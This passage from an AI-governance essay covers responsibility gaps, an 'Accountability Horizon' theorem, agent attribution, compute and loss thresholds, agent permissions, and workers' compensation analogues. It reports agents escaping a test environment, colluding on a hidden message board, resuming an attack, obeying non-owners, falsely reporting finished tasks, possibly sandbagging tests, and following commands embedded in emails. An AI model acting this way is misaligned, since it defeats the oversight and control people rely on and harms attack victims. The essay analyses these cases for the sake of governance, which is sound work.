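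Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, would replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" is a bad distribution of control over a system. The distinction helps governance because each problem has a practical remedy. Better records can help with the first, and a company can correct the second by giving someone the power to stop a system, as OpenAI has since tried to do.

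### Taking on a duty to answer

Kiener thinks in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Kiener means by responsibility strict moral answerability, the duty to answer for a harm even without being at fault. Someone has this duty if they caused a harm they were already obliged to guard against.

The main example is a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the child's parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he was careful. If an AI drives the lorry, the software engineers, testers, compliance staff, designers of the controls and the user may all owe the parents such an account.

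Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this as genuine responsibility. And when many people owe an explanation, each may leave it to the others.

Kiener has also argued that if nobody is answerable for what an AI did, someone who helped to develop or use it can choose to become answerable, even after the harm, much as someone takes on a duty by making a promise. A person can take on a duty to explain the harm this way, but not blame for it, because an innocent person doesn't become guilty by volunteering. Kiener makes this objection to the "blank check" proposed by Champagne and Tonkens.

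The obvious weakness is that nobody has to volunteer. Kiener suggests making answerability a condition of holding certain positions, which an employer or a government could do now.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Some mathematicians and philosophers have asked whether a complete account of responsibility is possible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a 2018 result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about group decisions like those of Da Silva's committees. If such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and avoids what they call "fragmentation" of responsibility, one person must be deciding for everybody. A committee without such a person can therefore have a gap or fragmentation even when no AI is involved.

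Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a similar result for groups of people and AI agents. They ask how anyone could divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, and set four requirements, which they call axioms:

- **Attributability:** nobody gets a share unless their actions affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome beforehand, knowing what they knew and how they were going to act.
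- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

According to the paper, these requirements conflict when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop and the agents are autonomous enough. The paper measures autonomy by multiplying the fraction of an agent's behaviour that its supervisor would not approve by the fraction of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot work out. An agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has an autonomy of 0.72.

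Let A be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loops, and N the number of members, human and artificial, in the smallest loop. Everyone in that loop has to forecast the behaviour of agents whose reasoning they can't fully see. The paper argues that nobody can therefore give certain outcomes a probability above 1 − A, so foreseeability limits each share to 1 − A. It also argues that nobody outside the loop affects these outcomes, so attributability gives outsiders nothing. Together, the members can carry at most

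N × (1 − A)

Completeness requires this total to be at least 1. When A is greater than 1 − 1/N, the total is less than 1, so nobody can take some of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. The contradiction follows from attributability, foreseeability and completeness alone.

In one of the paper's invented examples, a trading firm's smallest loop has three members, which puts the autonomy threshold at about 0.667. At an autonomy of 0.621, the members can carry 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is more than the 1 required. If autonomy rises to 0.7, they can carry only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The problem disappears if people review the AI's output and the AI does not adapt to their responses, because then there is no loop. The paper also reports 3,000 simulated groups that behaved as predicted, but these test only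 whether the formula is consistent with itself. The paper includes no measurements of real companies or AI systems.

### Problems with the proof

The limit on foresight looks wrong, because someone who can't see how an agent reasons may still know that agents of its kind often cause trouble. If nine in ten test runs ended in a break-in, anybody could forecast a break-in with 90% confidence without understanding the agents. The limit for a pair of agents, calculated in an appendix, includes this background frequency, but the main proof leaves it out.

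Limiting a person's share of responsibility to the probability of the harm is also much stricter than it sounds. Suppose a speeding driver has a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does. Under this rule the driver could bear at most 1% of the responsibility, although no AI was involved and most people would hold the driver fully responsible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. The theorem groups outcomes into kinds, but it still limits responsibility to the probability of each kind.

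The proof also leaves out the company that set up the loop. OpenAI's managers were not exchanging messages with the agents in July, but they could have stopped the tests, so they affected the outcome. The theorem covers only outcomes that no outsider affects, so it doesn't show that the managers were not responsible.

Finally, the shares include whatever responsibility goes to the software. If only people can bear responsibility, as *Agency and Architectural Limits* holds, the result is much more severe. In a loop with one person and two AI agents, the person's share can never exceed 1 − A, so any autonomy leaves some responsibility that no one bears. This would rule out a complete account of responsibility for many ordinary uses of AI, which is a reason to doubt the requirements.

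### Which requirement a legislator could drop

Even if the proof were sound, a legislator could avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the requirements. Strict liability gives up foreseeability, and accepting that some harm is nobody's fault gives up completeness. If only half the responsibility had to be assigned, the threshold for a loop of three would rise from about 0.667 to 0.833. A law could also relax attributability and hold a group responsible together, without establishing what each member contributed. Tibebu and Shemtaga find that this removes the contradiction entirely, and they compare it with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, which treat responsibility as collective. The remaining option is to keep all four requirements and either limit the agents' autonomy or break up the loops.

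Which requirement to drop probably depends on what the shares are for. Victims need someone to pay the whole cost, so a law on compensation should keep completeness and drop foreseeability. An assignment of blame can drop completeness instead, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not have foreseen, and no one loses money if some blame goes unassigned. The requirements clash only if one set of shares has to serve both purposes.

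The theorem is a poor reason to wait. If it is right, waiting will never produce a complete account of who is responsible for the systems it covers, and if it is wrong, it doesn't prevent anyone from acting. The paper goes too far in calling groups above the threshold "ungovernable", because rules set in advance don't require anyone to divide up responsibility.

### Finding out whose agent it was

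Investigators often lack basic facts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is usually split between two parties. The victim sees the attack, its traffic and the accounts used in it. The company that hosts the AI model sees every request to the model and the customer account behind it, but not what the agent does elsewhere. Nothing in July's attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

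Chocron and colleagues propose putting a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer support message. The company hosting the model can then search a short period of its records for the code and find the account. This identified the right session almost every time when the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide. An operator who is hiding can rewrite incoming text to remove the code, so for these cases the researchers use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing those features makes the agent less useful.

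The method works only if a company hosts the model, keeps records for long enough and searches them honestly, so it cannot find agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. It might not have helped much in July either, because OpenAI was running its own models. Hugging Face would have needed someone to ask the right company, and OpenAI would then have had to search its own research records.

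Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations can solve individual cases, but they worry that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

### Reconstructing what the agents did

Knowing who owns an agent does not settle who is responsible for what it does. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service and control of their own virtual computers. Some obeyed people who were not their owners. To protect a secret, one agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its email program instead, but did not properly check that the secret was gone.

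The researchers knew who owned each agent and had a full log of the chats, but this did not settle who was responsible. The person making a request, the owner who granted access and the company that trained the model can all contribute. Several agents also reported finishing tasks when they hadn't, so an investigator can't rely on an agent's own account.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an investigator needs to establish: what the agent did, the circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. One missing detail can make an answer impossible. For example, if a rule requires human approval before an agent sends a payment, but the log doesn't record approvals, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent broke the rule.

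Keeping such records appears to slow agents very little. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks each action before the agent takes it and writes a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But the system was less reliable at recording who had assigned a task than at recording which agent had acted. Many developers may not have even basic logging in place. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. These findings were security weaknesses, not missing records, so they are only indirect evidence about logging.

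Investigators can recover some information without ordinary logs. One technique hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, and in the main tests it matched 82–87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, it matched only 21–24%, while other methods matched at most 4%. But someone has to add the signal while the agent is writing, and Nian and colleagues note that an investigator cannot later recover details that nobody captured.

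### Why good records still leave a choice

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, show how much an investigator could do with nearly ideal records. In their system, every agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it was acting on. After an accident, the software sets aside commands that had no effect on the accident and looks for the smallest changes that would have prevented it. It then reruns the events to check.

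Each party gets a score between 0 and 1. If two commands were each enough to cause the accident, each sender scores one half, and if the accident needed both commands, each sender scores 1. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so this method does not impose the completeness requirement in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with faults deliberately added. They measured each method's error as the total difference between its scores and the correct ones. An AI model asked to name the culprit had an error of 0.589, and the best existing method had an error of 0.223. Audita's error was 0.159, even though it was not given the answers to the problems. Audita also blamed nobody in 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, while AI judges blamed someone every time, although their instructions allowed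 them to answer "NONE".

The comparison favours Audita somewhat, because Du and Chen calculated the correct scores using the same idea of responsibility that they built into their method. They also assume that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. OpenAI's agents used a message board that was not supposed to exist, and a system that recorded only approved channels would have missed it.

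Du and Chen kept the facts of each case the same and changed only the standard for what each party was supposed to do. The verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. The exact figure depends on the standards they chose, but the reason verdicts changed is general. Records can show that an employee saw an alarm and let a test continue, but not whether the employee was obliged to stop it, unless somebody has decided what employees must do.

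A government that holds back rules until responsibility is clear therefore also holds back the duties that would help to make it clear.

### What more time could bring

Some answers will probably come with time. Researchers are improving methods for tracing agents, and California's suit against OpenAI may show how judges decide what a developer should have foreseen. A legislator could reasonably leave room to revise a liability law after such a ruling.

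The facts of an incident get harder to establish as time passes. Companies keep records for limited periods, and some never create the records that an investigator would need. Few will collect evidence that could be used against them unless they have to, so if nothing requires them to collect it during the wait, many incidents will be impossible to reconstruct.

The moral dispute about harm that careful people cause may never be settled, but a legislature can still decide who must explain such harm and who must pay for it.

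To help test whether waiting is worthwhile, researchers could give the complete record of a real incident to several panels, each with a different view of responsibility, and ask them who should explain, who should pay and who is to blame. If the panels mostly agreed, the problem would be missing facts, and better records would fix much of it. If they disagreed, more facts wouldn't help, and someone with authority would have to choose. The case for waiting would be stronger if the panels began far apart but moved closer when researchers repeated the exercise a few years later, though the debate since 2004 gives little reason to expect this.

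## How to draw the boundary of what is governed

A legislature deciding who must explain an AI system's actions, or pay for them, has to say which systems its law covers. Once many agents can act for one company, the legislature also has to decide what counts as one system and how much each agent may do on someone's behalf. A law could cover every OpenAI model and still leave it unclear whether July's agents were one system or hundreds, and what each was allowed to do.

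### Why lawmakers count computation

Most laws on frontier AI use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a model is covered. Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and each of these steps is one operation (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations.

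The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the $500 million revenue test for SB 53's main duties also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

Lawmakers had good reasons to choose computation. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a rule can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. Larger training runs have usually produced more capable models. Only rich companies can afford the largest runs, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. Outsiders can also roughly check a company's figure against the chips it owns or rents.

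Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that these laws largely assume AI becomes more capable through more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo also suggested that pretraining might soon stop producing large gains, but this has not happened. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's main measure of pretraining has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

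In 2025 the more common worry was that the thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April of that year, and two above 10^26. They projected how much computation companies would devote to AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028 they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. These are not forecasts of how many models the laws will cover, since some will never reach the European or American market.

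Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A rule for every model whose training run was at least a tenth of that size would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a model would drop out of the rule once someone completed a training run more than ten times larger, even though the older model had become no safer.

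### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

It now looks as if a threshold can also catch too few models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many considerably fewer. They included some that had advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outside estimates had been far higher. Kumar and Manning's forecast relied on a public database of such estimates, so it may be too high.

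Whether a law covers these models depends on what it counts as training. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.) Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The two counts therefore seem to match, and a Claude model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" in California.

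Anthropic is probably still covered, because a company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. The word "most" leaves room for such a model, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. But California attaches most of its duties to frontier models, so a developer covered because of one very large model may have few duties for a smaller one that is just as dangerous.

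The disclosure changes much less in Europe. A model that used 5 × 10^25 operations is below California's line but at five times the EU's. The EU also counts computation used to generate artificial training data, which California's definition does not mention, so the same model can have a higher total under the EU's rules than under California's. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU's line if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it. Anthropic has not said whether any of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^25 operations.

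The gap in California could grow. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. California's law would then not cover that developer, however large its revenue, and New York's law has the same threshold. Nesov's guesses show how this could happen. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods introduced since then are three times as efficient, a company could now train an equally capable model with 10^26. Another threefold improvement would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25.

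Anthropic has wanted to lower the American threshold to 10^25 since June 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objecting that a federal bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks said Anthropic had written the bill. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 165 models gives his objection some support, because that is a lot for a rule aimed at a handful of companies. A revenue test like California's would address much of the objection, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

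### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to measure how well a model has learned instead of how much computation it used. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity, the other common way to report it, is e raised to the power of the loss.

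Pachocki suggests "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One condition for crossing them might be a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

That may happen soon. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November, and Cotra and Denain put the recent rate of improvement at about 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two or three months.

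Loss has some advantages over computation. It reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when there is still time to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks loss is a much better guide to pacing than computation alone.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compares it with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains:

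| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose by more than ten points.

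The OpenAI and Claude losses in the table are not comparable because each company uses its own text and units. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower. Developers could make the losses comparable by testing on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

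A company could also make its model's loss look worse than it should. 机器之心 lists several ways Kaplan thinks this could happen, including changing how the last part of pretraining is run or using a training objective other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic's automated audits gave its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19 and its largest, Fable 5.2, 2.67, where lower is better. This is only weak evidence for Kaplan's worry, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. OpenAI, conversely, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning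 without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

Most of these objections are to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they sound in the exchange. Loss seems most useful to a regulator as an early warning that a model needs closer examination.

### Limits based on capability

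If the aim is to control what models can do, the obvious alternative is to measure their capabilities directly. A threshold of 140 on Anthropic's scale would have covered o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, regardless of how each reached its score, but not GPT-4.5. It would also cover a small company that trained a very capable model cheaply.

However, a developer gets a model's final score only after training, when someone could already steal the model or it could escape. A general score is also only a rough guide to particular dangers. One model could score well mainly because it is good at mathematics, while another with a lower score is better at hacking.

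Kaplan argues that companies would find capability scores harder to game than loss, since they would have to make the product worse or lie about it. This seems too optimistic. A model's score depends on how long it may reason and which tools it has, so a company could lower the score by restricting either during testing, without changing the product. Anthropic's own comparison used the best internal settings for Claude and public settings for OpenAI's models. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose.

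Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models are nearing the top scores on the tests, so a regulator who relied on one fixed test might soon be unable to tell a strong model from a much stronger one.

### Regulating the company

A law could cover companies instead of models, which would avoid the need to measure models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, identified by a measure such as their spending on AI research and development. Financial regulators already supervise a bank as a whole instead of waiting for it to sell a particular loan.

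A company-level rule fits the July incident well. OpenAI was testing research models inside its own network, so a rule that began at public release would not have applied. The strongest models are often internal. In August 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. A company-level rule covers both released and unreleased models, and it doesn't need a new threshold whenever training becomes more efficient.

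A test based on company size misses danger from small companies. California's legislators found that models from smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). A revenue test would also miss a laboratory that raises billions from investors before it sells anything, though a spending test would catch it.

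Companies could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting themselves up or moving research to a partner. Counting affiliates together, as California does, prevents the simplest way of doing this. Companies would also argue about which spending counts as AI research, but auditors are used to such arguments.

Congress is considering a mixed approach. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would set requirements only for the most advanced models and vary them by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Someone would still have to define an advanced model, so the change from compute thresholds is smaller than it seems.

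### Regulating the activity

Some activities are risky whoever carries them out and whatever model they use, such as running hacking tests with reduced safeguards or using AI agents to develop the next generation of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Such a rule restricts only the use that worries people, so customers can still use the model during the wait.

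Regulators would need to see what happens inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and would have each company log every job on its chips. In their example, research on making models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing power without restrictions and 20% under an agreement to slow down.

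The obvious way for a company to get around the boundary is to relabel its research. An experiment that teaches a model to find flaws in software, for example, could count as safety research or as capability research. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they estimate that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be impressive if it worked, but nobody has yet tried it on a company that was trying to cheat.

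An activity rule also fails to cover activities that nobody thought to list. For example, few legislators in May 2026 would have listed "letting test agents leave one another messages".

These boundaries can be combined. For the leading developers, company size seems the best way to choose who is covered, because it changes slowly and is hard to hide. Particular activities can then trigger particular duties. Computation and loss can provide an early warning during training, and capability tests are the best way to catch a dangerous model from a company too small for the other rules.

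### Where one system ends

Even if a law covers every relevant model, inspectors who test agents one at a time can miss what a group of them will do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists let simple pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. When one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again.

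Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. They had to infer from stations' price changes which ones used the software, so the evidence is indirect. Still, an inspector who examined either station's software alone might have found nothing wrong.

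*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and several dozen colleagues, calls this kind of failure collusion, meaning cooperation that harms others. The other two kinds it describes are miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and conflict. The agents on OpenAI's message board also colluded in this sense, though they could communicate and one company ran them all.

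It is more practical to draw the boundary separately for each rule than to treat all agents that affect one another as one system, which could include half the internet. A duty to stop a dangerous run can cover everything that one company is able to shut down, which in July meant all the agents on the board. A duty to test should cover the model with the tools and instructions it will have, since these made a large difference in OpenAI's own tests. The model should also be tested with as many copies running together as the company intends to use.

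Agents belonging to different companies are harder to govern. If they meet on a platform, its operator can keep records and exclude agents that cause trouble. Pricing agents at competing petrol stations share no such platform, and competition law helps only partly. It usually requires an agreement between the companies, and software that learns by itself to keep prices high may never make one. This gap is a drawback of basing the law on agreements, but it does not justify legalising ordinary price-fixing until lawyers decide how to treat the software.

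A company might also divide one risky task among many accounts or subsidiaries so that no part looks large. Regulators could respond by counting together all agents that serve the same owner and purpose, but they would have to be able to trace those agents.

### How much authority an agent has

For decades, engineers have limited what programs may do. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended giving every program only the permissions it needs for its job. Under this principle, an agent that answers questions about invoices can read them but cannot send payments.

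Permissions can fail even when nobody breaks in. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a program that was allowed to write to a protected directory, which also held a company's billing records. A user who lacked that permission told the program to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the program overwrote the records. Hardy called the program a "confused deputy", because it used one party's authority to carry out another's request. AI agents are especially prone to this, since they read instructions and ordinary information in the same form. An agent asked to summarise an email may obey a command contained in it.

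As a remedy, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes giving each agent digital credentials that state which agent it is, whom it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. A bank or website could check these credentials before accepting an instruction. Such a check might have helped with the July agent that resumed its attack after another agent posted a go-ahead, because that other agent would have had no credential to show. But the agents had already escaped through flaws in their environment, and credentials don't stop an agent that can bypass whatever checks them.

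Limits on individual agents can also fail when agents create more agents. Suppose a company allows an agent to spend £10,000, and the agent starts 20 helpers with the same limit. Together the helpers can spend £200,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. A sensible rule would make the helpers share the original £10,000 and stop any agent from passing on a permission it doesn't have. The same reasoning applies to computing power and to the number of strangers an agent may contact.

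Money is fairly easy to limit in this way, but judgement is harder. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng and two colleagues distinguish five levels by what the user does, from operating the agent to observing it. At the fourth level, the user approves important actions. A law could require at least this much involvement before an agent did something irreversible, such as deleting a hospital's records. But people who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them, so the list of actions that need approval would have to be short.

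Regulators probably need less new knowledge to set these limits than to set a threshold for models. They can decide that an agent needs permission to make a large payment or start a thousand copies of itself even if they don't know how it reasons. The limits would also apply to agents built on small models, which compute thresholds leave out.

### A rough line, revised on schedule

No compute threshold will stay correct permanently, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a fixed threshold is too high by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of 27 after three. Legislators who waited another year for better evidence would have a better estimate of a number that had already changed. If they revised the threshold yearly, it would seldom be wrong by much more than a factor of three.

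Both laws provide for revision. The European Commission can change the EU law's threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature could ignore its recommendations.

A rough boundary that comes with a duty to report can also help produce the evidence for a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures voluntarily in 2026, and either could stop. Reviewers need figures from every large developer, including for models just below the boundary.

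Drawing a rough boundary and revising it regularly seems clearly better than waiting, at least for the largest companies, which would face some unnecessary testing and paperwork if they were wrongly included. The case is weaker for small developers, which might abandon a useful project because of a badly placed boundary.

Several findings would count against this view. Reviewers could check whether an unusual number of models finish just below the threshold. French companies tend to stop growing at 49 employees because many extra duties begin at 50, and AI developers might do the same at 9 × 10^25 operations. If they did so using methods that are harder to monitor, the threshold could be making AI more dangerous. Reviewers could also count how many serious incidents involved systems outside the law, and how many covered models turned out to have no dangerous abilities. If both numbers stayed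 high after two or three revisions, the revisions would not be working. And if legislators repeatedly left the threshold unchanged after being told it was wrong, the promise of revision would have helped a bad rule get adopted and stay in force.

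## Whether rules work while blame is unsettled: evidence from other fields

Nobody has years of data yet on how AI thresholds or reporting duties work. But governments have regulated other dangers before settling who was to blame, and researchers have had decades to study some of the results.

### Automatic payment for injuries at work

Around 1900, injured American workers had to sue their employer for compensation and prove negligence. The employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the victim had also been careless. *Economic Analysis of Workplace Injuries* explains that many accidents came from dangers that seemed inherent in the work, which made fault hard to assign. According to *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, only about half the families of workers killed on the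 job recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's pay.

Between 1911 and 1921, most US states adopted workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for almost any injury at work on a fixed scale, regardless of fault. In return, workers generally lost the right to sue. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, describe New Jersey's law, which gave a dead worker's widow and children 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks. Payment also became much more certain. In a 1915 survey, only 2.9% of bereaved families in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut had received nothing.

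The laws' effect on deaths depended on the industry. James Chelius studied 26 states from 1900 to 1940 and found that the laws reduced deaths from machinery, though a later reanalysis found smaller effects that could have been due to chance. In coal mining, Fishback studied 23 states between 1903 and 1930 and linked the laws to a 28% rise in deaths.

Fishback and Kantor think the difference lay in how cheaply employers could prevent accidents. Coal companies paid miners by the ton, so a miner earned more if he finished loading before he propped up the roof. Once he could count on compensation, he had more reason to take that risk. A mine supervisor might need a whole day to visit 60 miners, while a factory foreman could see 60 workers in two hours and could also put guards on the machines. Mine owners apparently found it cheaper to pay for the extra accidents than to prevent them.

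For a later period, Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that workplace death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. Every state had it by then, so they based the estimate on differences in benefits rather than on a comparison with states that lacked the system.

Insurers usually pay the claims, but an employer with many accidents pays higher premiums, an arrangement called experience rating. California's rating bureau, WCIRB, found that claims fell 17% more among employers newly subject to it than among similar employers who were not. Some of that fall may come from workers not claiming. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* cites a British Columbia study that found under-claiming was common, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Premiums may encourage employers to focus on post-injury events, not prevention*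 describes similar worries in Ontario. A scheme that charged AI developers for each reported incident would have the same weakness.

### No-fault motor insurance

In 1971 Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt no-fault motor insurance, and by 1975 16 states had it. Drivers claimed for their injuries from their own insurer, whoever had caused the crash, and could sue the other driver only if the injuries were serious enough. Establishing fault was often possible, but slow and expensive. The reform weakened liability without abolishing it, and left speed limits, driving licences and the criminal law in place.

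The effect of this on road deaths is hard to measure. According to Knowledge at Wharton, no-fault states had a fatality rate about 15% lower than other states between 1982 and 1994, but they also had less speeding, less drinking and better emergency services. Most had also made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, so a simple before-and-after comparison would combine the effects of the two changes.

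Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, dealt with this by using only the states and years that had compulsory insurance or no-fault. In simplified form, they estimated

deaths per person = state effect + year effect + β × no-fault + other factors

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Massachusetts and Texas, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country, such as safer cars. The other factors include income, unemployment and the share of trucks on the road. β is the remaining change in deaths associated with no-fault, which was about 6%.

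Cohen and Dehejia translate this into 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year, but that is about 6% of road deaths in all states. Only a minority of states had no-fault, so the actual toll would have been much lower. The effect was also smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when they looked only at the four years around each change in the law. But deaths were higher where the law made it harder to sue, as one would expect if liability mattered.

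Other researchers disagree. The Wharton study put the increase at 5.5–9.9%, after allowing for the possibility that states with many accidents were more likely to adopt no-fault. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) counts six studies that found between 2% and 15% more deaths and five that found no effect, including the study that covered the widest range of accidents.

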